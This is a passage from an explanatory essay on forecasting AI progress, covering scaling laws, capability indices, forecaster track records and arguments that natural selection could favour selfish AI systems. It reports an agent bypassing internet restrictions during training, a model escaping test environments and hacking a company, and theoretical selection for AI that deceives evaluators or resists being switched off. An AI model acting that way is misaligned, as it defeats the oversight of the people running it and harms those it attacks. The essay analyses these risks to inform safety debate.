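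OpenAI went further in September, after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

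These decisions count against any claim that competition prevents a leading company from stopping even briefly. But Barnett and colleagues predict only that delays will end, so a pause of a few weeks fits their view as well as Drago's. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after lifting the hold on its largest run. It said the later pause in training would end once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Its rivals went ahead, with Anthropic releasing a new model on 22 September and Google announcing one on 30 September.

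Competitive pressure had already weakened one commitment. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leading developers have never all observed a pause for years while any of them could have profited by breaking it, which would be real evidence that advanced AI can be prevented. Nor has anyone built a forbidden system after those developers agreed to such a pause and monitored one another, which would be evidence that advanced AI is inevitable.

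### Forecasting the cost of a technology

Forecasts of cost include dates and amounts, so researchers can check them against decades of records. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond did this for 53 technologies in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by a fixed average amount, μ, plus a random shock with variance K². The shocks persist, so if a breakthrough makes solar panels unusually cheap one year, the next year's change starts from the new price.

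A forecaster with m years of data estimates μ from the average yearly change and extends it τ years ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. The τ future shocks add a variance of K²τ. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year, so it contributes τ² times as much. Altogether,

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

In short forecasts, most of the error comes from the first term. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, and in longer forecasts most of the error comes from misjudging the trend. The table shows a typical error for a technology with K = 0.15, meaning its cost usually ends each year within about 15 per cent of the trend. A factor of 2 means the cost could easily be twice or half the forecast.

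| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 years of data | Typical error with 33 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | factor of 2.3 | factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | factor of 4.5 | factor of 2.3 |

In 2013, solar panels had roughly this K, about 33 years of data and a drift of −0.10, meaning that prices were falling by nearly 10 per cent a year. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years later, is e^(−1.7), or 18 per cent of the 2013 price. The typical error in the logarithm of the price is 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33), or 0.76, so the 95 per cent range is 4 to 81 per cent of the 2013 price. The chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 1 per cent.

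Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting. From each year in the records, they made forecasts using only the previous few years of data and compared them with what happened next. The errors grew as the forecasts looked further ahead, much as the formula predicts, but they were larger because a year of rapid improvement tends to follow another. Allowing for this raises the typical error by about 40 per cent, and raises the chance that solar panels will be more expensive in 2030 than in 2013 to about 5 per cent. By 2024 the wholesale price had fallen to less than a fifth of its 2013 level. The central forecast was a third, so the error was well within the expected range.

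Few technology forecasts include such a clear statement of their uncertainty. But the researchers chose technologies whose costs had been falling, so their results do not show how often new technologies get cheaper. Nuclear power, for example, mostly has not. The forecasts also assume that whatever drove past improvements will continue. The formula allows for uncertainty about the drift, but not for a change in it. Solar panels became cheaper partly because governments paid people to install them and manufacturers learned from making more. Without those subsidies, the price would probably have fallen more slowly, so the forecast also depends on policy.

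### A formula that reaches infinity in November 2026

Some extrapolations cannot possibly continue. Fisher and Severini recall that the historian Henry Adams, starting from the rate at which coal production was doubling, predicted in 1909 that the pace of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a similar forecast for the world's population, under the title *Doomsday*. They fitted a curve to estimates covering about two thousand years:

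population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero, and the population becomes infinite, on Friday 13 November 2026.

Under exponential growth, a population grows by the same percentage every year and never becomes infinite, but in this formula the percentage rises as the population grows. Von Foerster and his colleagues expected this because a larger population can share more knowledge and labour, which helps it produce more food and support still more people. The table compares the formula's results with United Nations estimates, in billions.

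| Year | Formula | Actual population | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% |

After forty years, the formula's figure for 2000 was only about 12 per cent too high, but its figure for 2020 was more than three times the real population. In the mid-1990s the curve and the real population crossed, so anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the formula was working well. But the growth rate had peaked at just over 2 per cent in the 1960s and was falling, while the formula required it to keep rising.

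Prosperity stopped leading to larger families, although food did not run out and more people probably did produce more ideas. Couples chose to have fewer children as child deaths fell, more girls went to school and contraception became easier to get. The average fell from about five children per woman in the 1960s to about 2.3 in 2020. This ended the link between rising wealth and faster population growth, which had held for most of the period that von Foerster's team studied.

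A reader in 1960 could have shown that the formula had to fail before 2026. It implied that by 2024 the population would be growing by more than a third a year. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of all people, so each would have needed to have more than one child a year. But the reader could not have predicted from this limit, or from two thousand years of data, that growth would begin to slow within a decade. On 13 November 2026 the world's population will be about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1 per cent a year.

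## Trends in AI capability

Von Foerster's formula fitted two thousand years of population data but failed to predict a change only a few years away. AI researchers have much shorter records, but some are very regular. The most regular is a language model's average error in predicting text, which falls smoothly as developers spend more on training. Average scores across many tests of ability have also risen steadily since 2024. Results on any one test are harder to predict, and two training runs that differ only in their random numbers can produce models with different abilities.

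### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. If it gave the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over many tokens. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss falls as a power of compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

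loss ∝ 1 / compute^0.05

Ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11 per cent, whether the model is small or large. Since no one can predict text perfectly, the loss can't fall all the way to zero. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind allowed for this with a formula that many researchers still use:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. Researchers estimate the other constants from small training runs. The formula also helps developers divide a budget between a bigger model and more text.

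Marin, an open project that trains language models, tested a scaling law by registering its forecast in advance. It predicted the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters to within 0.2 per cent, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. However, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) found that the standard error margins for such predictions are too narrow beyond the range of the data used to fit the formula, because they are calculated as if the formula were exactly right.

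OpenAI has published a record of how its models' perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) has changed over time. According to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #197*, the company suggested using it to measure the pace of progress. But a scaling law, like a climate projection, gives only a conditional forecast, because someone still has to predict how much compute people will buy.

### From loss to particular tasks

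A lower loss doesn't guarantee that a model can do more. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the rest it got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Small changes to an experiment could alter the pattern. On one test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which offered more answer choices and differed in other details.

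Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more optimistic. Working at Apple, they trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and related accuracy, Q, to compute, C, on each of twelve tests:

−ln Q = A / C^α

If α were 0.3, ten times as much compute would halve the left side, so the new accuracy would be the square root of the old one. An accuracy of 10 per cent would rise to 32, 56 and then 75 per cent with successive tenfold increases. The researchers used this law to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any model they had used to fit it. The average error was 2 percentage points. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

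The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed, forecast only a short way ahead and left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. When all the small models score zero, there is no trend to extrapolate, so this kind of forecast is possible only once models have begun to succeed at a task.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving the small models hints. They might show a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, much as it does with compute, so the researchers can use scores on the easier versions to estimate the curve for the original test. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the GSM8K score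 of one trained with a thousand times more to within 3 points of the true 25.9 per cent. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several tests and families of models, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

These results come from cases that are particularly difficult for ordinary methods, where some models scored zero and others did not. The large models already existed, so these were not forecasts of the future. A more basic limitation is that the first two kinds of hint require a correct solution and the third requires a stronger model. Neither is available for predicting when AI will first solve a problem that no one has solved.

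Other researchers have given up on finding one formula for every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from the past performance of openly available models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for a standard curve.

Better methods can also change the accuracy that models reach with a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of test results to estimate the best accuracy attainable at each level of compute. This maximum was mostly stable over time, except in mathematical reasoning, where it kept rising.

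### Same recipe, different abilities

Training usually begins with random parameter values and takes the text in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks that were identical except for a tiny change, with every other source of randomness removed. Altering a single parameter early in training made the two networks diverge, while the same change later had little effect. The distance between them did not grow exponentially, so this was not chaos in the strict sense. The two networks also performed about equally well, despite their different parameters.

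In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared language models trained from ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy barely depended on the seed, except in two runs of the largest model where the loss had suddenly spiked. But models of the same size often gave different answers to the same question. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For questions with four equally popular answers, two models would choose the same one about 63 per cent of the time.

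Whether a model acquires a particular skill can depend on the random seed too. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested the same models on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. Models that learned a skill did so abruptly, at an unpredictable point in training, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue the sequence, and larger models generally learned sooner. The jump came when a model learned which earlier words to use for its prediction. Copying those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump gave it most of the ability.

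An effect can vary in size even when it appears in every training run. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports nine training runs of one model in which accuracy on a task involving a repeated name always dipped below chance. It fell to 15 per cent in one run but only to 36 per cent in another.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that random differences between training runs can explain why abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They trained small models from hundreds of random seeds to add long numbers, then tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. As size increased, the share that did well rose gradually.

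Suppose models of five increasing sizes have a 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent chance of learning a skill, depending on the random seed used in training. Average accuracy over many seeds would rise steadily with size. A developer who trained only one model of each size might see three failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the skill requires a model of at least the fourth size. With other seeds, the apparent threshold could be at a different size.

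Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture that was one-tenth multiple-choice questions. Some versions scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, and others scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. A model three times as large reached roughly that level or better every time.

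All these models are tiny by current standards, and training a leading model many times would be far too expensive. Larger models acquire a given skill more reliably, so a leading developer can probably expect its model to have the skills that somewhat smaller models already have. Forecasters most want to predict the skills that no model has yet shown, and those are the most likely to depend on luck.

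### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Averaging over many tests removes much of this irregularity. The research organisation Epoch AI combines dozens of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch uses a statistical model to estimate each AI system's ability and each test's difficulty, assuming that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. Epoch can therefore compare systems that took different tests. The units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150.

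| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch finds that the highest score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch estimated about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5 after 13 months, a rate close to both estimates.

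The line was not straight before 2024, however. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at 8 points a year gives a score of about 154 for September 2026, which is 13 points too low, or nearly a year behind at the current pace. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Models without this training have improved by only 6 points a year since September 2024. Much of the steady rise therefore came from one change in method, and there was no sign of that change in the earlier scores.

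The leading company is much harder to predict than the highest score. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position changed hands 17 times after GPT-4 lost it in February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

More compute explains only part of the rise. Epoch estimates that better software reduces the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. If that continued, a company could still make considerable progress without buying more computers. But software improves because people do research and run experiments, so this trend also depends on what companies and governments decide.

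### From minutes to a working month

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that each model can complete with 50% reliability. This length is the model's time horizon. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February.

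The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the estimated doubling time depends on when the data begin. A working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, so reaching a one-month horizon would take about 3.8 more doublings.

| Data since | Doubling time | A working month is reached in |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 |
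| 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 |

Changing the starting year moves the date by 13 months. Recent data are a better guide if the acceleration of 2024 was permanent, but they cover fewer models, and trends estimated from short records are less reliable, as with the cost of solar panels. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, which would move the date to May 2027.

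The starting point is uncertain too. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 6 to 98 hours. The top of that range is four doublings above the bottom, a larger increase than from 12 hours to a working month. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model and lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays the forecast by one to two months.

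A bigger problem is that METR is running out of tasks that are long enough. In May 2026 it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. A model could therefore reach a one-month horizon without METR being able to confirm it. Even if METR did confirm it, the result would mean that the model succeeded on half of a particular set of tasks, not that it could replace an employee for a month.

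METR's time horizons and Epoch's index, the ECI, both accelerated in 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's time horizons are among the results that Epoch uses to calculate the ECI.

### How forecasts have turned out

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, made unusually specific predictions. It predicted that AI agents would score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best score that summer was about 75 per cent. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that the quantitative measures had advanced about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

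In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, 27 months after the start of 2025. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the same progress would take about 41 months, until mid-2028. This adjustment is rough because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The authors also graded their own predictions, which matters most for the qualitative ones, since grading those is partly a matter of judgement.

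Larger groups of forecasters have usually expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert thought AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on short-term questions, said 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent results on AI tests suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

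In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere suggests that one reason good forecasters might make this mistake is that expecting slow change works well for short-term questions but may fail over longer periods. Over a short record, a wrong forecast can also score better than a correct one. If a catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, there is an 82 per cent chance that ten years will pass without one, and a forecaster who put the risk at zero will then score better than one who gave the correct figure.

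Differing definitions cause further trouble. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five ways to specify "human-level" AI. *AI 2027* now forecasts an "automated coder", which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The forecasting website Metaculus has one question on "weakly general" AI, which must pass a few set tests, and another with harder tests that include assembling a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

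| Who made the forecast | What they were forecasting | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* authors, April 2026 | An automated coder | Between 2028 and 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including some physical skill | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

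The last row assumes that general AI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. Halving this gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of general AI by 2050, so the panel's answers imply that the year by which it is more likely than not would be later.

The first and last rows are about twenty years apart partly because they cover different events. AI could replace programmers at an AI company while still being worse than good lawyers or managers at their jobs. People disagree about how long that would last. Those who expect automated programming to speed up AI research enormously think the other occupations would follow within a few years. Others expect the remaining skills to need data, experiments or experience that faster programming can't supply.

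### What capability trends leave out

An accurate forecast of test scores can still give little idea of how AI will affect people's lives. In July 2026 Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reported that demand from AI companies had caused a shortage of computer memory, and that Apple, Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo had raised their prices. In one survey, 81 per cent of economists expected AI to add to inflation over the following year. Someone who had predicted the ECI perfectly in 2024 could not have foreseen these price rises without also knowing how much companies would spend, that only three manufacturers make the advanced memory AI chips use, and how slowly those manufacturers can build factories.

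Capability trends are no more useful for predicting how a system will behave. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 took considerable hacking skill, and a forecaster could have foreseen that AI systems would soon have it. Whether a system would use that skill against a real company during a test depended on its training and the precautions around it. According to Zvi, OpenAI had lowered the model's safeguards against hacking for the test and left it unsupervised for a week, although earlier models had escaped from their test environments. Another model with the same scores on every capability test might not have attacked anyone, and closer supervision might have stopped this one.

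People's responses are also hard to predict, and they can change the trend. Partly because of the break-in, more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI research. The companies' pauses that summer were too short to show clearly in an index that rises about one point a month. A long pause would make even a well-founded extrapolation wrong, just as the treaty on chlorofluorocarbons made Hansen's projection too warm.

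## Natural selection among AI systems

Some researchers expect competition to shape AI in the long run, whatever any developer intends, because a company that pauses its own training can't make its competitors pause theirs. They argue that systems good at gaining resources and influence will spread, and that people will gradually lose control to them. This would not require anyone to build a harmful system on purpose or any single system to seize power.

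### Three conditions, but no direction

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made this argument in 2023, starting from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies build many different models, they reuse code, data and methods from old models in new ones, and customers adopt some models far more widely than others.

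Hendrycks then considered which traits would spread. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent only not to get caught, the second agent has all the first one's options and a few more. It will therefore tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, a system that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because of their effects, whether or not the system has selfish motives.

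The three conditions guarantee that selection will happen, but not which traits it will favour. The Price equation, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives from first principles, makes this clear. It splits the change in a trait's average value from one generation to the next into two parts:

change in average = covariance of the trait with relative fitness + average change from parent to offspring

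The second part gives more weight to parents with more offspring. Suppose half of all AI agents take resources without permission, and this habit helps them spread 20 per cent faster than the rest. After one generation, selection alone would raise their share from 50 to 54.5 per cent. But if developers remove the habit from a tenth of those agents' successors, the share falls to 49.1 per cent. If they do this every generation, the share settles at 40 per cent. To eliminate the habit, developers would have to remove it from more than one in six successors in each generation.

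Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on two further claims: that harmful traits help AI systems spread, and that developers will not remove them fast enough.

### How closely AI resembles a beneficial mutation

| | A mutation in yeast | An AI system today |
|---|---|---|
| What reproduces | A cell, by dividing | Usually nothing by itself; companies train successors and run copies |
| What offspring inherit | DNA, with rare random errors | Code, data, methods and sometimes parameters, which developers change on purpose |
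| What counts as fitness | Number of surviving offspring | Number of copies in use, or influence on later models |
| What sets the selection pressure | The surroundings | Developers, customers, investors and governments |

The differences in inheritance make useful traits more likely to spread in AI than in yeast. Most beneficial mutations disappear by chance while they are rare, but a company can store a promising model indefinitely. Mutations in separate yeast cells cannot combine without sex, whereas developers can borrow from several competitors at once. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use could all evolve. HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, explains that such systems could pass on traits acquired during use and improve by design rather than by chance mutation. Stuff, a technology magazine,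 compares this to the way bacteria take up genes from one another. A language model might work out which abilities it needed to survive, then find and add the code for them.

Fitness is harder to define for AI than for organisms. A chatbot might run in millions of copies and contribute nothing to later models, while a model that is never released might write most of its successor's code. Advantages also change quickly. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage needs thousands of generations to spread through a population, but the typical leading AI model has kept its lead for only about seven weeks. Evolution is therefore a poor guide to which model will succeed. It might be a better guide to traits that help in almost any environment, such as being cheap to run or hard to remove.

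*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats the selection of candidate models through evaluation as the AI counterpart of differences in reproductive success. The greatest difference from natural selection is that someone has to design that evaluation and can change it.

### Competition between groups

Even if people control every AI system, competition between countries or companies might determine how people use those systems. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the result an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

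His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land and so supported larger populations. When the two fought over land, the farmers usually won. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. No one could have stopped this, because Stone Age people had no way of making an agreement that covered the whole world.

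Assadi accepts that competition seems weaker today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he thinks this puts them at an economic disadvantage. But he gives two reasons why societies' freedom to keep such practices may be temporary. If economic growth eventually stops and populations keep growing, people could return to bare subsistence, with nothing to spare for these practices. Technology also currently changes so fast that no way of organising a society has time to displace the others before conditions change. If technological progress slowed, selection would have longer to act.

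He identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that are profitable or militarily useful but harmful in the long run.
- Countries could coordinate without one, as fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did in the 1970s when they took turns at the best fishing spots and enforced the rules themselves.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that groups could safely ignore their competitors. The sea once protected hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands in this way.

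If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier safeguards are absent. If each safeguard has a 50 per cent chance, the minimum is 12.5 per cent. Assadi concludes that to be very confident of avoiding such a future, people would have to be very confident in at least one safeguard. But fairly high confidence in all three has a similar effect, since an 80 per cent chance for each lowers the minimum to 0.8 per cent. The true figure could be well above the minimum, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. It could also be below the minimum if Assadi's starting assumption is wrong and some societies can fall behind economically without losing control of their own affairs. The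 calculation also leaves out futures in which humanity dies out or AI takes over first.

### When the first AI systems behave well

Natural selection could weaken protections for humans without a sudden takeover or a badly designed first generation. Even if the first very capable systems care about people, defences against rogue systems work, and everyone agrees to reserve the Earth for humans, some systems will still put more of their resources into expanding than others. If their successors inherit this tendency, the lineages that expand fastest will own more and more, and those that spend resources on people will own less. Eventually, the agreement protecting the Earth may have few powerful supporters left.

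How long this would take depends on how much caring about people slows a lineage's growth. If a lineage grew 1 per cent more slowly per generation than its competitors because it looked after people, its share of all resources would fall from half to 0.7 per cent in 500 generations. If AI systems designed a new generation every day, that would take less than a year and a half.

Caring for people might take a far smaller share of resources, however. The Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that used the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone. If the caring lineages gave up only that sunlight, their resources would take about 1.5 billion generations to halve relative to the others', or roughly four million years at one generation a day. The greatest danger therefore seems to come early, while nearly all the energy, factories and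 computers are still on Earth and sharing them with people means giving up a large part of the total.

Intelligent systems could also foresee this process and agree to stop it. Assadi points out that AI might preserve a civilisation's values better than people can, because software does not age, can correct copying errors and can return to an earlier version if its goals drift. The systems would have to agree before competition changed the values they meant to protect. They would also need enough power to stop every defector, and Assadi warns that a world government with that much power could become a very stable tyranny.

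### A tree of self-designing programs

Kenneth Harris of University College London's Institute of Neurology built a mathematical model of AI systems that design their own successors. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore represents evolution as an endlessly branching tree in which each point is a program, each branch leads to a possible successor, and no program appears twice. Each program determines which successors it is likely to propose. People decide how much computing power each program gets, and that amount is the program's fitness.

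A program's long-term success depends less on its own fitness than on its descendants'. Let Z(t) be the size of its lineage after t generations, starting from 1. Each generation, the lineage grows in proportion to its members' average fitness, so

Z(t + 1) = average fitness × Z(t)

lineage exponent = the limit of Z(t)^(1/t) as t grows

The lineage exponent is the factor by which a lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants have a fitness of 2. Their lineage exponents are 1 and 2. After ten generations, A's lineage has a size of 3 and B's has a size of 512, so comparing only the fitness of the two original programs would wrongly predict that A's lineage would be larger.

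A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. If every program has a well-defined exponent, any branch with a lower exponent than the first program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

### Why fitness can fall to zero

According to a theorem by Ronald Fisher, average fitness cannot fall if there is no mutation. It can fall when mutation is frequent. A population on a high, narrow fitness peak may then lose to one on a lower but broader peak, because most of its mutated offspring are much less fit.

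In Harris's tree, fitness can fall much further. Suppose each program proposes only one successor, and fitness goes from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on towards zero. People can reduce the computing power they provide, but they have no better program to give it to. This example shows only that decline is possible. Real developers can go back to an earlier version, and Harris shows how much difference such a reserve makes.

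His weaker condition requires every program to have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a successor as fit as itself. If fitness has an upper limit, f*, the long-run geometric average of the population's fitness is at least ηf*. If η is a tenth, for example, this guarantees only a tenth of the maximum fitness, and average fitness may keep rising and falling forever.

His stronger condition requires every program to have a chance of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness must approach that limit, because locked copies with nearly the maximum fitness grow faster than everything else combined. Eventually almost the whole population consists of locked copies, so most self-design stops.

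If fitness has no upper limit, average fitness keeps reaching new highs, but a large share of programs can still have zero fitness. This happens if each program that sets a new fitness record has so many descendants that they far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, and many of those descendants have zero fitness.

### Useful or merely convincing?

High fitness does not guarantee that a program is useful, because fitness measures only how much computing power people give its successors. Harris proves that, under the stronger condition and when fitness has an upper limit, average usefulness approaches the level associated with maximum fitness, provided that expected usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and has no extreme values. That level might be disappointing, and even a high average would not be reassuring if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, since a tiny share of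 such programs could outweigh the benefits of all the others.

He then considers a case where people can't fully distinguish a capable program from a deceptive one. Fitness here is the sum of a score for real capability and a score for deceiving evaluators, and programs pass on the two traits independently. If capability can contribute up to 10 points and deception up to 3, a program reaches the maximum of 13 only when both scores are as high as possible. Under the stronger condition, the population therefore evolves towards maximum capability and maximum deception.

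This result depends heavily on assuming that deception always helps and has no drawbacks. If evaluators caught some deceptive programs and cut off their computing power, or if deception made a program less capable, the best combination could involve little deception or none. Harris recommends using objective tests instead of human judgement where possible. Programs might still exploit faults in the tests, but selection would no longer specifically reward deceiving people.

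His model leaves out communication and alliances between AI systems. Its programs cannot combine code from different lineages or respond to what people do, and people control the computing power throughout. Even so, things can go wrong, because people may reward the wrong traits.

### Domesticated or feral

Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions just as wolves do, but people have bred most dogs to be easy to live with. Replying to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that the evolution of AI is more like the breeding of dogs than the evolution of wolves. They say that the more that intelligent agents direct an evolutionary process, the less it resembles the kind Darwin described. Developers and customers can select for obedience and against aggression, so even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish systems. Such selection would make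 the covariance between selfishness and fitness in the Price equation negative.

The philosophers agree with Hendrycks on one point, that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed freely. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) says the crucial question in deciding whether to fear a superhuman computer is whether it evolved by natural selection.

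Müller and his co-authors make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. They think the danger could come well before AI reaches human-level intelligence, as viruses and bacteria show. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026), Boudry welcomes their approach but argues that the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest. His formal reply, listed in the prior probability blog post *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, calls evolvable AI "not yet a Darwinian threat".

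Domestication works only if breeders can see what they are selecting. Barnyard grass, a weed in Asian rice fields, has evolved to look like young rice because farmers pull up the weeds they recognise. The farmers control the selection and want fewer weeds, but they unintentionally favour the ones they mistake for rice. Harris's deceptive programs succeed in the same way.

Breeders may also want traits that harm other people. An AI agent that misleads its owner's competitors can be obedient to its owner. Customers will usually avoid a product that cheats them, but they have less reason to avoid one that cheats somebody else. The law can give them a reason to avoid it, if the authorities can detect the cheating.

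The most serious doubt is whether people will keep control of selection. According to HUN-REN, Müller and his colleagues want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Competing companies and governments now make their own choices, so central control would require much the same coordination that Assadi considers uncertain. Control could also fail if a single system escaped. Boudry himself notes that people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox, and that the replicators best at evading destruction are the ones that reproduce.

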